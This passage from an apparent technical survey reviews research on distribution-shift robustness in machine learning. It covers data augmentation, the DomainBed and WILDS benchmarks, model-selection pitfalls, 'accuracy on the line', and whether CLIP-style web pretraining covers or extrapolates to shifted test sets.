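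Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It alters each picture by passing it through a neural network built to reconstruct or sharpen images, while disturbing that network's weights and internal signals. They tested it on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of familiar objects. An ordinary network had an error of 63.9%, compared with 57.8% for DeepAugment and 53.2% for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The combination hardly changed the error on ordinary photographs (8.0% instead of 7.9%).

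The same study found that augmentation helped much less when the country changed. The error of networks trained to classify shopfronts in North American pictures roughly doubled on French ones, whichever augmentation they used. French shops differ in architecture and design, and distorting texture and colour does not reproduce those differences.

Comparisons on ImageNet-R also depend on how one measures robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares each model's accuracy on ImageNet-R with the accuracy predicted from its results on ordinary photographs. By this measure, an adversarially trained model does better than one trained with DeepAugment, but it is less accurate on ordinary photographs.

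### How similar are the augmentation and the corruption?

Even when the test corruptions are removed from the training operations, a model may still have trained on similar images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that several overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look much like motion blur. In their experiment, geometric augmentations helped against motion blur, while colour augmentations did not.

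To measure such similarities, they describe each transformation by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network, and take the distance between a corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Across networks trained with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

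A network's error on a distortion depends more on the closest training augmentation than on the typical one. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained it. This helps a designer who is unsure which of several distortions will occur, because a broad mixture can include a few examples of each.

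They also built a new benchmark to measure how much of the reported progress depended on similarity. They wrote 30 new corruptions, selected ten that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that they would be as hard for an ordinary network as the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
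| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix both improve on ordinary training by about nine points on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, the improvement is 5.3 points for AugMix and only 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. Without two of the ten dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian's improvement falls to 0.2 points (57.2% error, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training). The dissimilar corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, since five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop.

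Ordinary training data can also include the corruptions that a benchmark tests. Web collections contain many blurred, noisy and snowy pictures, so training on them may expose a model to most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures with similar colours, and another covers the picture with stickers.

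They took a large network pretrained on web images and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 training pictures with exactly these distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
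| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The average over the six distortions rises from about 57% to 88%, so knowing the exact transformation still helps a lot when a model has broad training data. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only to check that the distorted pictures contain enough information to classify them. They suspect that the fine-tuned network uses features that people would not. They also ask others not to train on the benchmark, since it would then no longer test unfamiliar distortions.

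### Which parts of the background should change?

Noise and stickers are unrelated to the label, but a background may be partly informative. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies data from environments that differ in both useful and useless ways. A fixed wildlife camera, for example, always photographs the same scene. The number of trees in the scene doesn't help predict which animals will pass, but the habitat does, because elephants live on the savanna in Kenya and not in the forests of Guatemala. The model often needs to use the habitat because many of the animals are blurred, distant or partly hidden.

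They divide the features of an input into four types:

| Varies between environments? | Predicts the label in new environments? | Wildlife example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The look of the animal |
| No | No | Which way the animal faces |
| Yes | Yes | Habitat |
| Yes | No | Number of trees |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, changes only features like the direction an animal faces. Augmentation for complete invariance randomises everything that varies between environments, including the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses the same four types.

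Gao and colleagues used knowledge of each application to design the targeted version:

- Wildlife (iWildCam): the training photographs come from 243 cameras. The augmentation cuts out an animal and pastes it onto an empty scene, but only one from a camera that has also photographed that species.
- Pathology (Camelyon17): the task is to detect tumours in microscope images from different hospitals, whose stains differ in colour. The augmentation varies the stain colours and leaves the shapes of the cells alone. Cell shapes also differ between hospitals, because some have more patients with advanced cancer, but they are a real sign of disease.
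- Birdsong (BirdCalls): the training recordings come from nine microphones. The augmentation pastes a bird's call onto a recording from the same region, which keeps background sounds such as local insects, and imitates changes in microphone settings.

### Why a useless feature does harm

A model may use the number of trees to predict the species even though the two are unrelated across all possible cameras, because they can easily be related by chance among the few cameras in the training data. For example, if the only two cameras with a fallen log both stand on the savanna, a model can use the log to recognise the savanna. Adding more cameras would correct this, but adding more photographs from the same cameras would not.

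Gao and colleagues analyse this in a linear model. The label depends on the object and on some useful attributes of the environment, but the learner sees only noisy versions of these attributes, mixed with useless ones. Let D be the number of training environments and p the number of features that vary between them. Let K be the error added by ignoring all p features. With unlimited examples from each environment, the expected error above that of the best model is:

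- at least K·(1 − D/p) without augmentation or with generic augmentation, if D is less than p
- exactly K if the augmentation randomises all p features, however many environments there are
- at most an amount that shrinks like (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

The simulations use 5 useful and 500 useless features, and the attributes vary ten times as much between environments as the features do within one. For these settings with 200 environments, the theory bounds the error at no less than 0.60K without augmentation and no more than about 0.06K with targeted augmentation. The other methods look better with small samples, which the theory leaves out. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation reduced the error, and randomising everything beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there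 were few environments.

The test environments here come from the same pool as the training environments, and only average error matters. Arjovsky found that ordinary training is the best choice in this case for a designer who knows nothing else. Targeted augmentation does better because the designer also knows which features are useless.

### Results on wildlife, pathology and birdsong

The table shows performance in new environments. The score for wildlife and birdsong is macro F1, which combines missed and false detections for each class and gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

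| Training | Wildlife, macro F1 | Pathology, accuracy | Birdsong, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| IRM | 27.8% | 62.4% | 28.3% |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3% | 75.3% | 31.8% |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% | – | 33.7% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

The gain over the best generic method is largest for pathology, at 15 points, probably because the augmentation varies almost exactly what differs between hospitals. IRM did no better than ordinary training on two of the data sets and only half a point better on the third.

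Keeping the habitat raised the score by 1.8 points for wildlife and 4.1 for birdsong, compared with pasting onto any background. Pasting within the same country gave almost the same wildlife score (36.7%), so the rule for choosing wildlife backgrounds seems to preserve geography well. Some generic methods made results worse. MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures, lowered the wildlife score to 28.9%, perhaps because blending also damages useful features.

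For wildlife and pathology, Gao and colleagues chose the settings of every method using labelled data from additional cameras and another hospital. They did not do this for birdsong, so the gain there does not depend on such data. Targeted augmentation gave smaller gains when they fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained model. Performance rose from 96.0% to 97.1% for pathology and from 43.5% to 45.5% for wildlife.

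Whether to keep the habitat also depends on the expected shift. Keeping it suits a designer who will install more cameras in the wild. A designer who wants to classify animals in zoos should randomise the habitat too, because an elephant in a zoo may well stand in front of a forest.

### Can the transformation come from data?

AutoAugment, which appears in the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy on ordinary images, so its choices reflect what helps under P. If every husky stands on snow, nothing in such a search favours an operation that removes the snow, because the snow predicts the breed perfectly in the held-out images too.

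Several training environments provide more evidence, and Gao and colleagues suggest that future methods could infer the useful background features directly from them. Their rule for wildlife already does a little of this by inferring which habitats suit a species from the cameras that have photographed it. The rule requires a record of which camera took each photo, and it can only use the backgrounds those cameras captured. If every camera that had photographed a husky faced snow, the rule would paste huskies only onto snow.

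An image generator trained on other pictures could put the huskies on lawns without cutting and pasting. Its training pictures would supply the knowledge of what dogs on lawns look like, but the designer would still have to ask for a new background and check that the generator had not changed the dog.

With unlabelled test pictures, a network could also learn to make training pictures look like test pictures. This has the same weakness as matching representations. In the earlier example, where huskies and greyhounds exchange backgrounds at test, one network could swap the backgrounds and another could swap the dogs, and both would produce the right mix of test pictures. But swapping the dogs produces greyhounds labelled "husky" and huskies labelled "greyhound", so a classifier that learns these labels perfectly will get every test picture wrong.

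## Do robustness methods beat ordinary training in controlled comparisons?

Papers that introduce a robustness method usually report that it beats ordinary training. This comparison is hard to interpret if the new method also used a larger network, stronger augmentation or more careful tuning, so several large studies have tested many methods under the same conditions. These studies mostly cover general-purpose methods, which use data from several environments but no description of the shift.

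### DomainBed

The best-known of these studies is DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It uses seven image data sets, each divided into environments. Each environment serves in turn as the test set, while the others provide the training data. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and selected one. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

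The table compares ordinary training with three of the eight other methods. CORAL matches the averages and covariances of the network's features across environments. IRM looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

| Data set | What differs between environments | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
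|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4% | 77.7% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 47.2% | 46.4% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
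| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 41.8% | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |

CORAL had the highest average of the nine methods, but its lead of 0.2 points is about one standard error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of selecting a network, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than a point under any of them.

Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results of specialised methods, for example by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 points on Office-Home. They suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They add that their result does not refute the earlier work, because some of the competing methods might improve on ordinary training if they used the same techniques.

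Ordinary training in this comparison still uses some prior knowledge. For photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a pretrained network and used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. They used no augmentation on the digits, because anyone who knows how a synthetic data set was made also knows which transformation would solve it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that the test environments may not be new to a model trained on web-scale data.

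### Choosing the settings

Someone has to choose one of the 20 networks, and the best choice depends on the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- Training environments: set aside some examples from every training environment, and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them.
- A held-out environment: train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and do the same for each of the others. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the highest average.
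- Test data: choose the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment.

The second and third columns below show accuracy on Coloured MNIST when colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training but only 10% at test. The last two columns show averages over all seven data sets.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training, colour reversed | IRM, colour reversed | Ordinary training, average | IRM, average |
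|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A held-out environment | 10.0% | 10.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test data | 30.0% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's average ranks eighth, sixth and second of the nine methods under the first, second and third ways of choosing, respectively. Ordinary training ranks third, fourth and sixth.

Model selection explains why IRM fails on the reversed colours. In the pooled training data, predicting from colour is right 85% of the time and predicting from shape is right 75% of the time. Choosing a network by its accuracy on the training environments therefore favours one that uses colour, even if IRM has produced one that uses shape. Holding out one of the two training environments for selection doesn't help, because colour is still right 80% or 90% of the time there. It also leaves IRM with a single training environment,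 and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Choosing settings by accuracy on a held-out environment can even make results worse. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. A network that learns the colour rule in the first environment is right only 10% of the time in the second, and one that learns the opposite rule in the second is right only 20% of the time in the first. Settings that prevent the network from learning anything would score about 50% in both, so they look best. This is probably why ordinary training fell from about 73% to about 46% on Coloured MNIST when the test environment was one of the two with the usual colours. Coloured MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which ordinary training's overall average fell.

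Choosing a network by its performance on test data uses direct knowledge of the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one test measurement per network, after a fixed number of training steps, and do not consider this kind of selection a valid way to compare methods. A choice among 20 networks conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but on the reversed colours it raised IRM's accuracy by 55 points and ordinary training's by 20.

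Choosing a model on a held-out environment requires a different kind of knowledge: someone has to record the environments and believe that the test environment will differ from them in roughly the way they differ from one another. An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the available environments matter. Adding a version of the coloured digits in which colour was more weakly but still positively correlated with the label left a large performance gap between the worst and the typical test environment. The gap was much smaller when the correlation in the added version was reversed.

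Choosing settings using the training environments also assumes that test examples resemble training examples. A designer who knows about a shift knows that this assumption is false. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider choosing settings a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they consider a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose them.

A designer who can name the unstable feature may be able to choose a good model without test data. On the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the held-out training examples. If the designer expects 10% at test, each example where colour agrees gets a weight of 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, and each example where it disagrees gets 0.90/0.15 = 6. The weighted accuracy is then 10% for the colour rule and 75% for the shape rule, as it will be at test. A designer who knows only that colour will become unreliable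 can give the two groups equal total weight, in which case the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule still scores 75%. Tuning on worst-group accuracy, as in the Waterbirds experiments, works for a similar reason. None of these methods works for the huskies, because the held-out data contain no pictures of huskies on grass.

### WILDS and accuracy on the line

Sketches and rotated digits are rather artificial tests of robustness. WILDS, a benchmark collection that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, uses shifts from real applications. These shifts span medical images, satellite images and text (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking GA²Ms*). The earlier augmentation experiments used wildlife and pathology data from WILDS. On both datasets, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training, while targeted augmentation helped.

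Many specialised methods may improve accuracy so little because accuracy after a shift often depends mainly on accuracy before it. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a study of more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts in vision and language. Accuracy nearly always fell after the shift, but when each model's accuracy on Q is plotted against its accuracy on P, the points often lie close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. In most cases the pattern held across architectures, amounts of training data and optimisers, including for models trained with robustness methods.

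The line provides a way to separate robustness from general quality. If L is the line fitted to ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model f is

accuracy on Q − L(accuracy on P).

Suppose the line predicts 60% accuracy on Q for a model with 80% accuracy on P, and 66% for a model with 85%. A method that raises accuracy on P from 80% to 85% and accuracy on Q from 60% to 66% has no effective robustness, because any other way of improving the model would probably have done the same. A method that leaves accuracy on P at 80% but raises accuracy on Q to 64% has an effective robustness of four points. Some pretrained models also lie above the line.

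Because the line appears so regularly, Miller conjectures that it reflects properties of the benchmark data and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove the drop in accuracy. The line also suggests picking the model with the highest accuracy on P and expecting it to be among the best on Q.

### When does a shift expose an unstable feature?

That policy fails badly on the coloured digits. Suppose a classifier follows colour for a random share c of the digits and shape for the rest. Its accuracy in per cent is

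75 + 10c on P and 75 − 65c on Q.

Each point of accuracy gained on P by using colour lowers accuracy on Q by 6.5 points, so the line slopes downwards. But if colour still agreed with the label 80% of the time at test, accuracy on Q would be 75 + 5c. Colour would be unstable, since it agreed 85% of the time in training, but the classifier that relied on it most would do best on both distributions. A test can show that relying on colour is risky only if colour becomes a worse guide to the label than shape.

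Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show accuracy on the line. They call such benchmarks misspecified because researchers use them to measure robustness to unstable features, even though the shifts don't penalise models for using those features.

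The checks covered data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). One example the article gives of where a shift would matter is a chest X-ray classifier that detects a drain instead of a collapsed lung. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that break the usual relations in the data, such as a pandemic.

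Stanford HAI also repeats their advice not to average over data sets. In the DomainBed results, the average hides a large difference between data sets. With settings chosen on test data, IRM scores 0.3 points higher than ordinary training on average, but it gains 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST and loses an average of about 1.8 points on the other six data sets.

A common reply is that the line appears in so many benchmarks that features that help on P and hurt on Q may be rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that pooling different kinds of test example can produce the line. Suppose 90% of the test examples follow the training pattern and 10% contradict it. A new model improves from 80% to 90% on the first kind and falls from 50% to 20% on the second. Its overall accuracy rises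 from 77% to 83%, which hides the drop on the second kind.

Their method finds groups of similar examples in standard benchmarks on which the line breaks down. Searching many possible subsets can also turn up such groups by chance, so the finding is more convincing where the examples clearly have something in common. Even if harmful features are rare, the average is little help to a designer who already knows that one is present.

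### Comparisons from 2026

Two studies from 2026 test newer methods and other kinds of data. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with eight methods for data that combine several sources, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, then chose among them by performance on the training environments. As an upper reference, they also trained networks on the test environment.

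| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% | 45% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon characters (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
| Sentiment in a new collection of videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

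Dong and colleagues describe the improvements over ordinary training as marginal. This fits the sentiment task but not the motor faults, where the best method gained more than eight points. However, the table favours the specialised methods because it reports the best of eight, selected after the test results were known. MBCD, the best method for the kitchens, came last on motor faults, just below ordinary training.

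Three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, each had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several training environments. MOOSA gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points, CMRF between 0.4 and 5.0, and JAT between 0.5 and 4.1. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting the features of one source from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several sources. CMRF is designed to stop one source from dominating the others during training, and JAT trains features to be indistinguishable across environments.

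*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The experiments tested transfer to new data sets and to new positions on the body. The twelve alternative training objectives rarely gave consistent gains over ordinary training. Among single changes, those to the network architecture gave the clearest gains. Combinations of objective, architecture and initial training often did better than their parts, but which combination worked depended on the model and the shift.

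Choosing a network was again a large part of the problem. Napoli and Borin compared the saved version of each network that performed best on the training environments with the one that performed best at test. For the strongest combinations, choosing on training environments achieved 53% of the improvement possible with the best choice when the data set changed, but only 26% when the phone's position changed.

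Position also affected the sensor data more than the choice of collection did. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable), data from two positions in the same collection scored 0.91 on average, compared with 0.78 for data from the same position in two collections. A designer who knows that users will carry the phone on the upper arm would probably gain more from a few labelled recordings from that position than from another training objective.

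### Does one shifted test set predict another?

A designer who has no test set for the expected shift might have one for a different shift. That test set could serve instead if models that stay accurate under one shift also stay accurate under the other. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this for language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned two model families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. They trained each model on pairs from either SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested it on seven other datasets.

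Two of the large models trained on SNLI illustrate the problem. Random guessing scores 50% on every test set.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (no shift) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 are almost equally accurate on SNLI and MultiNLI. OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS, so a designer who had only one of these last two test sets would be wrong about which model is better on the other.

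At every checkpoint during fine-tuning, Boglioni and colleagues also predicted each model's accuracy on each shifted test set from its accuracy on the original one, and subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. The remainder resembles effective robustness, except that the prediction curve is fitted to checkpoints of one model instead of to many models. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of shifted test sets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in different models. The pattern did not become clearer in larger models.

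The results come from a single task and from models fine-tuned on at most 128 examples. Boglioni and colleagues also could not rule out that some of the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. But the results suggest that a robustness score on one shift is weak evidence about robustness to another, even when both shifts concern the same task.

### Weak methods or unsuitable benchmarks?

The small gains in these comparisons might mean that the methods do not work, or that the benchmarks contain few of the shifts the methods are designed to handle. The data sets give some support to the second explanation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven data sets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the relation between image and label. They also ask why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic images to recognise cartoons, when collecting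 a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

Similarly, Zhou and colleagues argue that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet their conditions for removing unstable features, because the unstable signal is simple and changes a lot. The subtler, more complicated shifts in DomainBed can violate those conditions.

Some benchmarks also change the meaning of the labels, which no robustness method could be expected to handle. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi and Clark, 2026) describes a large collection of videos from head-mounted cameras in which annotators labelled tearing open one sachet "tear" and another "open". The best methods reached only 24.9% accuracy on it. The paper introduces a smaller benchmark with nine clearly separated categories instead of 60 verbs, on which the same methods averaged 55.7%, though part of the increase must come from having fewer categories. A simple two-layer network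 was competitive with specialised methods on both benchmarks, so cleaner labels alone did not make specialised methods worthwhile.

But unsuitable benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because IRM often fails even on data that suit it. It scored 10.1% on the reversed colours when its settings were chosen on training environments. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports another failure.

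In this 2026 paper's experiment, with 5,000 digits from each training environment, ordinary training reached 27.2% accuracy on the reversed colours and IRM did worse. According to the paper, IRM did worse because it enforces the wrong kind of invariance for these data. The paper's own method, which first infers from the data which kind to enforce, reached 45.2%. But IRM scored 66.9% on reversed colours in its original paper, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) lists the same figure, so the training budget and the choice of settings probably matter too.

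Where IRM helps, more data can reduce its advantage. In a version of the coloured digits that Zhou and colleagues used, IRM beat ordinary training by 3 points with 500 training examples (72% against 69%) but by only 1 point with 2,000 (91% against 90%).

Methods do better when their built-in assumptions match the shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed connected regions from the middle of 40 data tables and tested on the removed rows. The relation between inputs and output stayed the same, so a model that assumes smooth relations had a good chance of predicting the outputs in those regions. Their model, which adds up smooth functions of one or two columns, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular decision-tree method (p = 0.006). Assuming smoothness would not help if a column's relation to the output reversed.

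Knowing the particular shift can help much more. On the version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on the matching background, *Invariance Pair Guidance* reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. Its method uses a few paired examples to show the network which differences to ignore. Whoever chooses those pairs has to know that the background is the problem.

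## Does large-scale pretraining replace knowledge of the shift?

A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures almost certainly includes huskies on grass, so the model's designer might not need to label backgrounds, edit photographs or even know that the background will change. This is probably the best argument that known shifts are no longer a special problem, and broadly trained models keep much more of their accuracy on shifted test sets than earlier models did.

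### The record from CLIP to 2026

Most of the evidence comes from test sets that show ImageNet's object classes in different forms or settings. ImageNet-R, which appeared in the augmentation experiments, contains paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

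CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures by matching each one to its caption. It can classify a photograph without any labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and choosing the closest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on seven shifted test sets as on ImageNet itself. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. The best CLIP model was no more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-101, so being a better classifier in general does not explain the smaller gap.

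*DINOv2* (2023) compares pretrained networks by fitting a simple classifier to their features. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 34.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 21.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion web images, reached 87.8% and 66.4%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet has risen from 76.2% for the best CLIP model of 2021 to 83–85% for the newer models in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025).

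The strongest general-purpose models of 2026 still lose accuracy on harder visual tests. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for models that had not trained on its benchmark of 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as completing jigsaws and folding shapes.

| Model | Standard puzzles | Out-of-distribution puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

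The benchmark's "out-of-distribution" label is relative to the other half of its data. These models were trained on neither half, so their accuracy may drop on the out-of-distribution half because it is harder. The drops are therefore weak evidence about distribution shift, but they do show that broad training has not made accuracy uniform.

### Coverage or extrapolation?

There are two main explanations for the success of broad training. The coverage explanation is that web collections already contain sketches, paintings and huskies on lawns, so the test sets are no longer shifted. The extrapolation explanation is that a network trained on varied data learns features that also work on pictures unlike any it has seen. If coverage explains the results, a web-trained model is little help to a designer who expects test pictures of a kind that is rare on the web.

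Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, first tested whether captions were responsible for CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with class labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two kinds of training led to about the same accuracy on the shifted test sets, and neither network was nearly as robust as CLIP.

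They then kept a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr pictures but removed nearly all of the language. A network learned features from the pictures alone, then learned to classify from the 11% of pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a network trained with CLIP on the same collection. Both networks had greater effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet, meaning that their accuracy on the shifted test sets was further above what their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

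Fang and colleagues also found no benefit from the wording of the prompts or from CLIP's loss function. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation is the choice of pictures. That explanation is compatible with both accounts, because a varied collection could either cover the test styles or teach better features.

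### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

If coverage is the explanation, removing the relevant pictures should remove the robustness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried this with about 200 million web pictures from the LAION collection, plus the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they removed every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training picture was. The remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

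Removing 8.3 million pictures very similar to the test sketches from the pretraining data lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would reach roughly 14%. The removed pictures therefore accounted for about 5 of the 36 points of advantage, which seems to favour extrapolation as the explanation.

However, the procedure left most other sketches and paintings in place. It might remove a sketch of a husky that resembled a test picture but keep sketches of cats, horses and other dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures in such a pruned collection were still renditions, such as sketches and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions, and used the classifiers to build a collection of 57 million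 pictures, almost all of them photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed the two styles.

| Training data (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was similar with 4 million and 57 million training pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

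The two experiments are easier to reconcile if a network can combine what it learns from different pictures. It could learn about sketches from sketches of cats and about dogs from photographs of dogs, so it may recognise a sketched dog without having seen one. The 2023 paper left this possibility open. If networks can do this, the training data must cover the parts of a test picture but not every combination of them. Pictures of other dogs on grass might then provide much of the coverage the husky classifier needs.

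Some extrapolation remains without this help, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for test sets with many classes. Networks trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

A network can also learn to handle a shift from another network. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained student networks to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, while DINOv2 had learned from 142 million. The largest student reached 73.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 74.6% for a DINOv2 network of the same size. ImageNet contains few renditions like those in ImageNet-R, so the student probably learned to handle them from DINOv2's responses to photographs. A designer who inspects only the pictures used in the last stage of training could therefore misjudge which shifts a model can handle.

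### Distortions that are rare on the web

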